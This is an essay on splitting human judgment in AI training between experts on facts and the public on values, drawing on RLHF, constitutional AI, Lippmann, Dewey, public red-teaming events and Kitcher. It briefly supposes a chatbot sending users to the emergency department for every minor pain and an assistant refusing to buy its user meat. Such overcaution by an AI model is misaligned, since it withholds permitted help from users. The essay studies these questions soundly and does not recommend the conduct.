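# Dividing oversight of AI between experts on facts and the public on values

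## The proposal and how human judgment enters AI systems

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots collect human judgments to train the systems and to check how they behave. The division proposal is about whose judgments they should collect. Experts would judge matters of fact (what is true, what will probably happen), and the general public would settle matters of value (what is good, what is acceptable, what matters more). Political thinkers argued over a similar split between specialists and citizens in the 1920s.

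An invented example shows the kind of judgment that experts and the public would divide. Late one evening, a user tells a chatbot that one side of their chest has been sore since they moved furniture the day before, and that they now feel slightly short of breath. The system drafts two replies, and someone has to judge which is better. Reply A tells the user to go to an emergency department that night. Reply B says a strained muscle is the most likely cause, lists the signs that would call for an ambulance, and advises seeing a doctor if the soreness lasts.

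Part of that judgment looks factual. The proportion of people describing these symptoms who turn out to have a heart attack or a clot in the lung doesn't depend on anyone's values. The same is true of the harm a night's delay would do to those people, the number of users who would act on Reply A, and the time, money and further tests a needless visit would require. Another part looks evaluative. Two doctors could agree on all of those figures and still choose differently, because one thinks catching a rare emergency justifies sending many healthy people to hospital and the other doesn't. They might also disagree about whether a chatbot should press the user toward a decision or only lay out the odds.

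A rater (a person who judges an AI system's outputs for training or checking) usually gives one answer that covers both facts and values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 essay by OpenAI researchers, pointed out that asking people whether something is "better or worse" mixes the two. It gave three examples of statements that could count as better: rain falls from clouds, rain is good for plants, and many people dislike rain.

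A factual question is one whose answer depends on how the world is or will be, whatever anyone wants. Questions about people's likes can be factual too. For example, a survey can find out how many people dislike rain. A value question asks what is good, acceptable or more important, and the facts alone don't answer it. Whether most people would prefer the more cautious reply from a chatbot is a factual question, but whether the chatbot should be that cautious is a value question.

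An expert here is someone whose training or track record makes their answers to a particular kind of factual question more reliable than most people's. A cardiologist knows how heart attacks present but may know very little about how people react to an alarming message on a phone. Some writers on AI also speak of normative experts, such as moral philosophers, who would answer value questions. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, weigh that idea against democratic alternatives. The division proposal gives normative experts no special role.

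The public is everyone whom the system's behavior affects, including people who never use a chatbot but wait in the emergency department behind people who do. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) defines its "stakeholder population" in much this way, and adds that some stakeholders, such as small children, might need others to speak for them. Nobody can consult everyone, so a sample has to represent the public, and paid raters don't do so merely because they lack medical training.

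### From ratings to a trained model

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. At that stage it makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida and an internet gambling law. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps.

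The process begins with raters, who see a prompt with two or more candidate replies and rank them by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Often they mark a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers may keep only which reply won. As Lambert notes, a rater may face two wrong answers, and the data will still record the less bad one as preferred.

If several raters judged the same replies, the developer has to combine their judgments, by majority rule or by recording the share who preferred each reply. The choice of method can change the result, as in Conitzer and colleagues' example of 23 voters ranking three options, where three well-known counting rules produce three different winners. If each pair of replies has only one rater, the developer still combines judgments, though less visibly, in the next step, by fitting a single score to everyone's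 ratings at once.

That score comes from the reward model, a second program, usually itself a language model, which learns to predict the raters' choices and gives every reply a number. In a standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that raters prefer A to B depends only on the gap between two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scoring until these predictions best fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then serve its purpose, which is to score replies that no person has read. But it gives each reply only one number, without separately recording how likely a clot is and how bad a wasted night would be.

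In the last step, the chatbot generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The raters' preferences in a limited set of examples then affect the replies that all users get. If raters tended to prefer Reply A, for whatever reason, the chatbot will mention emergency departments more often to users with sore chests. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the ratings, but someone still has to decide whose ratings to use.

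In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as now only one of several components of this kind of training. Another component needs no raters because a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics. Models also supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, and Lambert says people remain essential for establishing correct answers and for work at the limit of what models can do.

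### Written principles, rules and checks

Human judgment also enters AI systems through written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model applies them. The model revises draft answers to follow a principle, such as being truthful, and the revised answers become training examples. It also compares pairs of replies under a principle and picks the better one, as a human rater would. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a current document of this kind. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it directly in training to produce examples and rank responses.

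A rule describes behavior that anyone can observe in the output, whereas a principle can be broad. Lambert reproduces a scoring sheet for a request about museum artifacts, on which naming exactly five artifacts is a hard rule and using engaging language is a principle. Counting the artifacts takes almost no judgment, but the model that applies the sheet has to judge whether the language is engaging. For the user with the sore chest, "lists the signs that call for an ambulance" would be a rule, while "shows appropriate caution" would be a principle that leaves the contested part of the question to the model.

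*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. That seems right, but a citizen can read and approve of a principle calling for "appropriate caution" without knowing which reply the chatbot will send.

The remaining route for human judgment is checking a system's output. Before release, people or models grade its answers to test questions, though people generally still have to write the questions and settle the correct answers. After release, users rate replies with a thumbs up or down, or choose between two replies. Companies may train on this feedback or only use it to compare models. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, suggest that systems could also use a score built from rules to hold back bad replies before users see them.

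None of these techniques determines who should do the judging. Steingrüber and Baum reject the association of RLHF with democratic judgment and constitutional AI with expert judgment. Specialists could supply all the ratings for RLHF, and the affected public could write the constitution. The division proposal is one way of choosing who judges.

### Three forms of the proposal

The simplest form sends some questions to one kind of rater and some to another. Coyne matches tasks to raters in roughly this way, distinguishing raters who extend the designers' judgment, those who supply evidence, and those who exercise authority. A question about a medication dose calls for people who can tell whether the answer is right, while a question about repeating offensive words from popular music calls for people who can show what a community finds offensive. The symptom case is hard to divide this way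 because "Which reply is better?" is a single question, and whoever receives it judges both the facts and the values.

Division by dimension gives both groups the same question but has them score different qualities of the replies. Doctors would score both replies for accuracy, and a panel from the public would score them for acceptability, including whether the degree of alarm is reasonable. Coyne recommends something close to this, with a separate set of ratings for each quality and separate raters, instructions and aggregation methods for each set. Some qualities may need splitting further. Helpfulness, for instance, covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a doctor is especially qualified to judge perhaps one of those.

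In division by level, the public endorses objectives instead of judging individual replies. Objectives are outcomes to reach or avoid, or values to respect. In the symptom case, two objectives might be that people with a dangerous condition reach care in time and that the chatbot doesn't frighten people into unnecessary visits. Experts then write rules they predict will serve the objectives, such as advising emergency care whenever chest soreness comes with breathlessness. Konya and colleagues tried this form of division on conversations about mental health.

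All three forms require the same four tasks. First, someone has to decide which questions are factual and which are evaluative. This gives them some power, since the public has no say over questions labeled factual. Second, experts have to give their verdicts, and they will sometimes disagree. Third, someone has to find out what the public values, through a survey, an assembly or a panel of raters. Fourth, someone has to combine the results, because the chatbot must send Reply A, Reply B or something better, and neither a probability nor an attitude to caution is enough to choose one.

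### Why experts, and why the public

The argument for using experts is that judging some answers takes specialist knowledge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may depend on detailed knowledge of medicine and law that the person answering lacks. It also warns that advanced systems may give plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. A lay rater who can't spot the error will reward the answer, and training will then produce more like it.

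Conitzer and colleagues, however, expect input from a broad group to improve accuracy on questions of fact as well, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. The classic support for this view is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters seldom meet those conditions. If most people share one false belief about what a heart attack feels like, asking more of them won't correct it. The argument for experts is therefore strongest where most untrained people share the same false belief, which is probably the case in much of medicine.

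The argument for letting the public decide questions of value is that everyone has equal standing on them. A medical degree or a job at an AI company doesn't make one person's view of how much caution is worth count for more than another's. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes companies that define truth and proper behavior for a global audience as exercising "private, unaccountable sovereignty". Leaving the task to whichever raters sign up is hardly better. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing these self-selected pools with panels chosen by lottery with demographic quotas, so that a narrow group doesn't set the values.

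Steingrüber and Baum reconstruct the argument for giving everyone affected a say in an AI system's values. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove that theirs are correct, so whoever sets the system's values can't justify them to a dissenter by pointing to the truth. Giving everyone affected a say would offer a political justification instead. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy its user meat. They doubt that the refusal always amounts to coercion, because a user who can easily switch to another assistant is like a shopper at a vegan supermarket. The argument is stronger when users have fewer alternatives. For example, a patient whose clinic routes every inquiry through one chatbot can't switch to a less cautious one.

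Equal standing does not ensure that the public will choose well. Majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms in the past, and *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) stresses the difference between the legitimacy of a process and the quality of the norms it produces. A defender of the division proposal can accept this, because the public's claim to set the level of caution does not depend on being wiser than the doctors. The experts' claim does depend on being right more often than others. If doctors predicted emergencies no better than anyone else, that would remove the justification for their half of the proposal without weakening the public's claim.

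## Lippmann and Dewey on what experts and the public can judge

The division proposal assumes that the public can do its part. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, doubted this in two books of the 1920s. The philosopher John Dewey read and praised both books but concluded that ordinary people could judge more than Lippmann thought. Both men wanted trained investigators to find the facts, but they disagreed about who should receive those facts and what the recipients should decide.

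### Lippmann: facts for officials, a yes or no for the public

Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) begins with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. It had no telegraph cable, and the mail steamer called once every sixty days. When the steamer came in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks, during which they had gone on treating one another as friends. Lippmann thought everyone was in much the same position on most public matters, because the world is too large and changes too fast for anyone to know it firsthand. People act on a simplified picture of the world, which he called a "pseudo-environment", but the results of their actions depend on the world as it is.

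Lippmann's best example is from September 1919, when several US senators read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast under British orders. The first to speak wanted to investigate whether the report was true. Half a minute later, a colleague asked what would have happened if marines had died. Soon the Democratic leader was defending the landing against Republicans who opposed the League of Nations, and both sides were treating the report they proposed to investigate as true. A few days later, an official account showed that the Italian government had asked for the marines. The senators had known their own values throughout, but had applied them to a false report.

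Lippmann (1925) made the same point in *The Phantom Public* with a joke about a professor who walks into a tree at dusk, takes it for a man, and apologizes for having mistaken him for a tree. The professor has excellent manners, and his only error is factual.

A supporter of the division proposal can accept all of this, and part of Lippmann's remedy too. Lippmann wanted independent expert staffs to establish the facts before anyone made a decision. He complained that officials gathered their own facts and decided, and social scientists explained afterward why the decision had been wise or foolish. Newspapers couldn't take the place of expert staffs, because they had a reader's attention for perhaps half an hour a day and were reliable mainly where some institution had already kept a record, as when a county clerk registers a bankruptcy. The media scholar Michael Schudson (2008), in *The "Lippmann-Dewey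 Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, notes that Lippmann's models were bodies like the Census Bureau and the Geological Survey. Their experts were to have no stake, as experts, in which decision the officials made.

These reports, however, would go to officials and managers and hardly at all to citizens. Lippmann observed that railroads already published their accounts, but only some executives, bankers, regulators and shippers read them. Citizens had jobs to do and children to raise. A five-hundred-page civics textbook he had been reading listed the problems of cities, banks, farms and foreign affairs, but gave students no guidance on whether to spend a given day on the Brooklyn subways or the Manchurian Railway.

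Lippmann also argued that asking citizens to vote more often had not helped. The number of eligible voters had tripled since 1896, and reformers had introduced direct primaries and referendums, yet turnout in presidential elections fell from about 81 percent in 1896 to 52 percent in 1920. These figures are weaker evidence than Lippmann suggests, because they show that many people stayed home, not that they would have judged badly.

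In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann leaves the public only the role of supporting or opposing the people who act. A vote is a promise of support, much like a boycott or applause, and can't express what a voter thinks about policy. When a dispute becomes a crisis, members of the public should look for rough outward signs of which side is following a workable rule and which merely wants its own way, and back the side with the rule. They needn't decide which side is right, and Lippmann expressly frees them from any duty "to attempt justice or impose a moral precept".

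Lippmann's reason was partly the public's ignorance, but he also thought the public had no shared moral code to apply. For example, no principle determines how many manufactured goods a bushel of wheat ought to buy in 1925 compared with 1913. Farmers and manufacturers have to reach a settlement both can accept, and Lippmann expected it to fit the case better than anything outsiders imposed.

Lippmann therefore gives the public a much smaller role than the division proposal, which leaves value judgments to it. In the case of the user with the sore chest, the division proposal would have the public decide how much caution is worth. Under Lippmann's scheme, the developer, the hospitals, the doctors and perhaps a patients' association would bargain over that among themselves. An expert bureau would supply figures but wouldn't decide the question. The public would hear about the issue after a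 death had made the news, and would then back whichever side offered a rule and seemed likely to keep to it.

This argument is mostly about time and position rather than ability. Schudson stresses that an "outsider", for Lippmann, is anyone at a distance from the matter in hand, so everybody is an outsider on almost everything. A defender of the division proposal can reasonably reply that forty citizens paid to spend three weekends learning about chest pain stop being complete outsiders, and several present-day exercises in public input depend on this. Lippmann wanted an ideal that citizens could normally live up to, not one that only exceptional groups might occasionally reach. But the division proposal requires only a small group to be well informed. It also requires everyone else to accept that the group speaks for them, which may be the harder condition to meet.

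### Dewey: the wearer and the shoemaker

Dewey accepted most of Lippmann's diagnosis. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), based on lectures he gave in 1926, he acknowledged his debt to Lippmann in a footnote and added examples of his own. One was the federal plant at Muscle Shoals, a wartime project to manufacture nitrogen. Deciding what to do with it afterward took knowledge of chemistry, farming, industry and finance. Few voters had that knowledge or the time to acquire it, and the legislators who had to decide faced the same difficulty.

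But Dewey defined a public differently. When people's dealings with one another have serious and lasting effects on others who took no part in them, those others share an interest in controlling the effects, and that interest makes them a public. The patients who wait longer because a chatbot sent healthy people to the emergency department are a public in this sense, though they may never find out why the wait was long. Dewey thought the usual trouble was that people can't trace the consequences they suffer, so they can't recognize one another or organize. But this is a lack of knowledge, which better inquiry and wider publicity could reduce.

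Dewey took seriously the case for leaving matters to specialists. Sanitation, housing and the adjustment of taxes look like engineering problems, and people don't design engines by majority vote. But he replied that specialists are at their best carrying out a policy someone has already framed, so the argument assumes that the hardest part, framing the policy, is already done. He also thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and develop private interests. Finally, he argued that if the masses were as ignorant and willful as advocates of expert rule claimed, they would hardly submit to it quietly. This last argument shows only that expert rule would be unstable. The objection about losing touch is stronger because it gives a reason to expect the experts to get things wrong.

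Dewey compared the public to a person wearing a shoe, who knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. He thought experts should discover the facts and make them known to everyone. Citizens need to be able to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns, but they don't need the skill to carry out the investigations. Dewey thought people exaggerated how much intelligence this takes. He argued that nobody could tell how well the public might judge while secrecy and propaganda kept the facts from it. He also argued that people can do more when they have better tools and more shared knowledge. For example, a mechanic in the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not have done.

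Dewey's shoe comparison is much closer to the division proposal than anything in Lippmann, but it doesn't match exactly, because the wearer who says the shoe pinches at the heel is supplying a fact. Similarly, a user with a sore chest knows whether the chatbot's message sent them out of the door in a panic or persuaded them to go back to bed. A scheme that sent every factual question to doctors would miss this. A defender can fairly answer that users are the experts on their own fright, but that puts people with no credentials on the factual side of the division. Experts are still needed to find out how many other users felt the same, since that takes a survey and someone who knows how to run one.

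Dewey also cared about how the public reached its judgment. He thought majority rule by itself was as foolish as its critics said, but that it had merit because people have to argue before they vote. In arguing, they make their needs known and change their views to accommodate those of a minority. A poll of people's existing preferences would miss most of what he valued.

Dewey's argument was weakest where Lippmann's was strongest, on how little time people have for politics. Dewey conceded that movies, radio and cars competed with politics for people's evenings, and he never really said who would find the time for the discussion he wanted. He hoped it would happen in local communities where people talk face to face, but admitted that he couldn't predict whether these would recover.

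### Aims that change along the way

Dewey wanted people to treat every policy as a working hypothesis and revise it once they saw its consequences. The division proposal can easily accommodate this. If a rule for the chatbot fails to get people with dangerous conditions to care in time, the experts change the rule but not the objective.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey extended the same thought to the aims themselves. He used a comic tale by the essayist Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burned down with pigs inside, the owners found that they liked the taste, and they then burned down a house whenever they wanted pork. Dewey observed that this would not be ridiculous if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means of reaching it, but people laugh because they can see that pork isn't worth a house. On his account, an aim is a provisional plan that includes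 some estimate of what it will take to achieve, and someone who learns that the estimate was wrong has reason to want something else.

This part of Dewey's argument counts against a clean split between facts for experts and values for the public. The public might endorse timely care and the experts might write a cautious rule, but six months later emergency departments could be so full that people with strokes are waiting in corridors. The citizens who endorsed the objective may now want a less cautious chatbot. They may also conclude that they had cared all along about something broader, such as the health of everyone who depends on the hospital. They couldn't have given the experts this aim at the start because they didn't yet have it.

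One reply is that nothing they valued has changed. Lamb's villagers presumably liked having houses from the beginning and had simply never compared a house with a dinner. If so, the public could state in advance what trade-offs it would accept, such as how many needless visits for each emergency caught, and the experts could work out the rest. This would help only with harms that somebody has foreseen. If users learned from repeated alarms to ignore medical warnings altogether, the citizens would not have said how to weigh that harm, because nobody would have asked them. It is also doubtful that many people know what trade-offs they would accept before they have faced the choice.

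A better reply is to repeat the process. In each round, the public endorses an objective, the experts try out a rule, and the public sees what happened and either endorses the objective again or changes it. Dewey recommended a similar division of labor himself, and his argument is against doing it once and in a fixed order. But each round takes time, and whoever chooses which results to show the public can steer what it wants next. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who drew on Dewey in his account of how citizens should guide research, faces the same difficulty.

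### A debate assembled later

According to Schudson, the "Lippmann–Dewey debate" never took place, though readers today usually encounter these books as its two sides, with Lippmann arguing for rule by experts and Dewey for democracy. Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books favorably in *The New Republic* and then gave his lectures. Lippmann never replied, and Schudson knows of no contemporary who saw the reviews as a notable confrontation.

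Scholars constructed the Lippmann-Dewey debate between 1986 and 1996, largely under the influence of the media scholar James Carey. Carey wrote that Lippmann looked to a class of experts, "a new order of samurai", to mold the public mind. Schudson could not find the samurai phrase in Lippmann's work. He guesses that Carey and others, baffled by Ronald Reagan's America, were mourning a public life they felt the country had lost.

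The older picture persists in *The death and life of the American newspaper*, where Alterman describes the expert bureaus of *Public Opinion* as judging the government without much concern for democratic preferences. He also says that Lippmann never explained what part the public would play, but Lippmann did so at length three years later in *The Phantom Public*. Alterman reports that Dewey called *Public Opinion* perhaps the most effective indictment of democracy as people then conceived it. Dewey was referring to a particular conception of democracy, and in a review quoted by Schudson, he found in *The Phantom Public* faith in a "pruned and temperate democratic theory". He did suspect that Lippmann was attacking a straw man, since few practicing democrats had ever expected so much of the ordinary citizen.

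Schudson argues convincingly that Lippmann's experts advise and do not govern. He is less convincing when he writes that he has found no passage where Lippmann calls voters incompetent. Lippmann lists the belief that all of the people are competent among the fallacies of democracy, and he gives voters only a small role. Schudson also has criticisms of Lippmann, including that he trusted experts too much and assumed opposing interests could be reconciled once everyone had the facts. He adds that experts in a democracy seldom bully the officials who consult them and more often keep quiet about what they think. Doctors whom a developer pays to judge its chatbot might well keep quiet too.

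### Public tests of AI systems

Lippmann and Dewey have reappeared in discussions of red-teaming, a computer security practice in which people deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developer can find the weakness. In August 2023, people attending DEF CON, the largest annual computer security conference, red-teamed language models from leading developers at a public event that the White House had announced in May. Three researchers observed the event, followed others over the next year, and interviewed 28 people who do red-teaming as professionals, amateurs or educators. One competition invited the public to find ways of making image generators produce harmful pictures. In another project, experts tested what five leading models told people about elections. An event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, emphasized collaboration more and combined red-teaming with exploring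 how the systems might be used in Black life.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of feedback that organizers want from the public. Instrumental feedback is used to improve a system. For example, a tester reports that the chatbot recommends the emergency department for every minor pain, and the developer measures how often this happens and tries to reduce it. Deliberative feedback is part of public oversight itself. The same chatbot reply might start a discussion about whether a clinic should put a chatbot between patients and nurses, and who gets to decide that. The researchers don't rank either kind above the other.

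Most versions of the division proposal collect instrumental feedback, even when they ask about values, because they use the answers to train or check a system whose existence is already settled. A citizen who objects to the clinic having a chatbot at all can endorse objectives for it without ever getting a chance to raise that objection. Dewey would have noticed this omission, though Lippmann might have thought it realistic.

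The people interviewed disagreed about who counts as an expert on harm. A safety specialist who had helped organize one competition thought a broad range of people has to keep defining what "safe" means. Another organizer, whose field is risk management, thought the public just wanted protection and had no interest in how developers build these systems. That is close to Lippmann's view of the ordinary citizen.

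The participants also made claims about facts. One argued that AI systems harm Black people because the systems have less data about them and so don't recognize when something is offensive or wrong. That claim includes a hypothesis about causes, from someone who had seen the problem, that engineers could test. Finding failures on demand is a different skill. One organizer remarked that some people will always do far better than everyone else at such challenges, while a participant in Tulsa thought the event had overwhelmed beginners. The people best at finding failures may have no special insight into which ones matter most.

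The interviews are good evidence of how people in this field think about the public and how little they agree. They can't show that lay testers catch harms that specialists miss, because nobody compared what the two groups found. The researchers also describe Lippmann as favoring rule by experts, a reading Schudson rejects, but their distinction between the two kinds of feedback doesn't depend on it.

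Dewey insisted that specialists should be made to take account of what the public told them. One industry practitioner pointed out that nobody outside AI companies knows how users' ratings and reports affect later training. A community college student who took part in a red-teaming event saw some good in it but worried that the companies were getting credit for listening while they collected her data, which they valued more than her opinion.

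## Well-ordered science and other plans that separate ends from means

Dewey wanted experts to inform citizens and citizens to judge, but he didn't set out a procedure for this. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed one for scientific research in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). He was mainly concerned with how a society should decide which questions its scientists study. He calls research "well ordered" when it follows the agenda that informed citizens would choose if they took one another's needs seriously. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson have proposed similar splits for government as a whole.

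### From wishes to a research budget

Kitcher's procedure starts with a group that represents the whole society. As Eigi (2016) explains in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, each member arrives with preferences about which research to pursue. These preferences express the member's values but also depend on their beliefs. For example, someone may want money for a cancer treatment mainly because they think a cure is close.

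Scientists then tutor the group, explaining which lines of research are open and what each could contribute to knowledge or to practical life, and the members revise their preferences. The scientists' role is to supply facts, although it is hard to explain why a project matters without bringing in values. Next, the members tell one another what they want, learn what people outside democratic societies want, and revise again so that nobody's interests are unfairly ignored. At this stage the citizens supply facts about their own needs as well as values. Finally, they draw up one list of desired outcomes with a weight for each, by consensus if they can and by voting if they can't. Only the citizens set these weights, which are value judgments.

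Experts then estimate how likely particular projects are to produce the outcomes on the list. This is factual work, and Kitcher assumes that the experts are objective and have no stake in the answer. A disinterested arbitrator uses the weights and probabilities to work out how to divide a given budget. In Jamieson's (2002) summary in *Science's Social Responsibility*, the arbitrator draws up several possible agendas and the citizens vote for the one that best reflects the community's wishes. The citizens also set moral limits on research. When results come in, the group repeats the steps to decide how to use them. It may also change its list, which allows for Dewey's point that people revise their aims as they learn.

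Suppose the citizens give lasting protection against malaria a weight of 10 and a better cholesterol drug a weight of 4. The experts think that a given sum has a 10 percent chance of producing a malaria vaccine and a 50 percent chance of producing the drug. If the arbitrator multiplies weight by probability, the vaccine scores 1 and the drug scores 2, so the drug gets the money even though the citizens cared more than twice as much about malaria. The citizens may accept this, or they may think that people at risk of malaria shouldn't lose out because their disease is harder to prevent. The weights did not include that value judgment, but the final vote lets the citizens act on it.

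### Informed votes that nobody has to cast

Kitcher couldn't leave the research agenda to scientists, because he thinks science has no built-in aim that would settle it. Scientists look only for significant truths, and which truths are significant depends on people's interests, much as the features worth putting on a map depend on what the map is for. Research also does harm, for instance by making new weapons possible. Someone has to weigh the benefits and harms to different people, and Kitcher doubts that any objective theory of well-being would let them do this. He also holds that no one is an expert on value judgments, as Brown notes in a review of *Science in a Democratic Society*.

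He rejects a simple poll just as firmly. He calls this "vulgar democracy", which Henry Richardson, in another review of the 2011 book, defines as "unconstrained majority rule by untutored citizens". Kitcher thinks untutored wishes already harm science policy. They displace more important questions, and researchers learn to appeal to them by advertising good projects in misleading terms. He also objects that disadvantaged groups go unheard because neither funders nor scientists represent them, and that money for a worthy aim may go to a poor line of research. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply collects similarly untutored preferences.

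Kitcher doesn't expect anyone to hold the discussion he describes. In 2001 he wrote that a population-wide version would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people are imperfect and their deliberations are costly. By 2011 he had expanded the imaginary group to represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born, and he called such a conversation impossible in practice. In his view, real institutions only have to "generate roughly the right results".

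This makes the ideal unlike an election, whose winner has a right to office because people actually voted. A ministry that consulted nobody could in principle run perfectly well-ordered science if it guessed correctly. Eigi records that the philosopher Helen Longino warned of elitism, and that Jeroen Van Bouwel pointed out that a central planner could do the job by giving every scientist orders. Kitcher replied to Longino that he was describing an ideal and that finding a way to approach it would take a great deal of empirical knowledge, which he invited social scientists to help provide. That is a fair answer to the complaint that he left out the practical details, but it doesn't rule out a central planner.

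### Whether the ideal can be justified or followed

In 2001 Kitcher defended the ideal by observing that democratic societies take democracy for granted, and can therefore apply a democratic standard to science without first agreeing on what the collective good is. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, answers that people also agree on the value of truth, yet Kitcher denies that this agreement settles the goals of science. The question is why democracy is valuable, and whether those reasons extend to a hypothetical vote.

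The usual arguments for democracy mostly don't apply to imaginary debates. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in politics improved citizens' characters, but nobody takes part in an imaginary debate. Others argue that democracies tend to pick better policies. One can imagine voters who meet every condition of Condorcet's jury theorem, but this doesn't help an official who can't tell how they would vote. Keren adds that if officials could get all the benefits of democracy by considering what ideal voters would choose, this would be a powerful argument against holding real votes.

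Equality looks more promising, and Keren suspects that Kitcher's view really rests on it. But if everyone has equal rights, including a right to property, some people will spend their own money on research that the majority wouldn't choose. Researchers who devote their lives to questions of pure curiosity have the most at stake in them, so weighing everyone's well-being equally would give those researchers a greater say on such questions. Political equals might also decide democratically not to run their laboratories by vote.

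Kitcher's 2011 book offers a different foundation, a theory of ethics on which a moral conclusion is correct if everyone would endorse it in an ideal conversation. Keren replies that people in such a conversation might endorse utilitarianism, for example, the view that people should bring about the greatest total well-being. Following utilitarianism might then mean giving control over research to quite different people.

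Keren's points about imaginary votes are hard to answer, but they barely weaken the case for a scheme that consults real people. They count against a developer that works out what well-informed citizens would want without asking any. The points about equality apply more widely. People at high risk of a blood clot have more at stake in a chatbot's caution than people at low risk, so giving everyone an equal vote may not treat them equally.

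Keren would keep Kitcher's deliberators as a source of warnings. If they would reject the actual agenda, something may have gone wrong, and if they would reject one's own priorities, one should reconsider them. Even this modest use requires some idea of what the deliberators would say, and Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can have any such idea.

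Kitcher had already answered the complaint that his ideal gives little guidance. He said critics were confusing an ideal with the means of reaching it, and that without some idea of the destination, reforms would be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi accepts the distinction but replies that nobody knows what the destination is. John Rawls, whose theory of justice also depends on imaginary deliberators, made their task as simple as he could by hiding from them who they were, giving them all the same basic wants and offering them a short list of principles. Philosophers still dispute whether he inferred their choice correctly. Kitcher's deliberators have a harder task, because they keep all their differences, speak for the entire world and have to decide how much support every possible research project should get. Larroulet Philippi also borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people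 can recognize an improvement, such as less gender discrimination, without any picture of a perfectly just society.

Kitcher does say how ideal deliberators would divide up medical research. Critics say that only a tenth of its resources go to diseases responsible for nine-tenths of the world's burden of disease. Kitcher thinks the deliberators would replace this with a "fair-share principle", under which each disease should receive research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to tackle. Larroulet Philippi points out that they might just as plausibly favor the people who are worst off, or spend extra on the harder diseases so that every patient has the same prospect of a treatment. A principle based on suffering from disease also wouldn't help them compare medicine with education or cosmology. In 2002, Jamieson similarly suspected that Kitcher didn't clearly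 separate his own views on science policy from whatever the procedure would produce. Jamieson imagined a policy that brought enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst off, who would lose so little that they would hardly notice. Kitcher might oppose it, but Jamieson saw nothing to stop the deliberators from adopting it.

It doesn't help that Kitcher's example is an easy one. As Keren observes, neglecting poor people's diseases would be unacceptable on any plausible view of equality, so nobody needs ideal deliberators to condemn it. Ideal deliberators would be more useful in contested cases, but Kitcher concedes that their decisions are often hard to predict.

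### Teaching citizens without steering them

The 2011 book does contain a practical suggestion, which Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, say most critics have overlooked. Kitcher recommends citizens' panels and juries, and above all a version of deliberative polling. In this method, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of people learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions. In Kitcher's version, experts first explain a scientific consensus and the evidence for it. The citizens then hear challenges to the consensus and the scientists' answers, and keep asking questions until they have resolved their doubts. Afterward they explain to everyone else what convinced them.

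This seems a reasonable way to help people assess a well-supported finding, but it would be an alarming way to find out what they value, because the only outcome it allows is that everyone agrees with the scientists. Irzık and Kurtulmus think that such one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination". They add that it assumes the citizens trust their tutors, when the loss of trust in science was the problem Kitcher set out to solve. They would choose tutors without conflicts of interest and tell the citizens about the tutors' records, which are easier to judge than climate physics. They would also have the experts listen to the citizens, since laypeople sometimes know things experts don't.

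Kitcher reduced the scientists' influence over values between the two books. Brown explains that in the 2001 version, scientists could judge which questions were significant and hand the result to the deliberators. In the 2011 version, participants in the ideal conversation decide what is significant. But someone still has to choose what to teach the deliberators. Doctors preparing a panel to decide how cautious a chatbot should be could begin with a patient who stayed home and died, or with one who died in the corridor of an overcrowded emergency department. Both stories could be true, and the panel's view on caution might well depend on which it heard first. Tutors who disagree with one another would help, provided someone other than the developer picks them.

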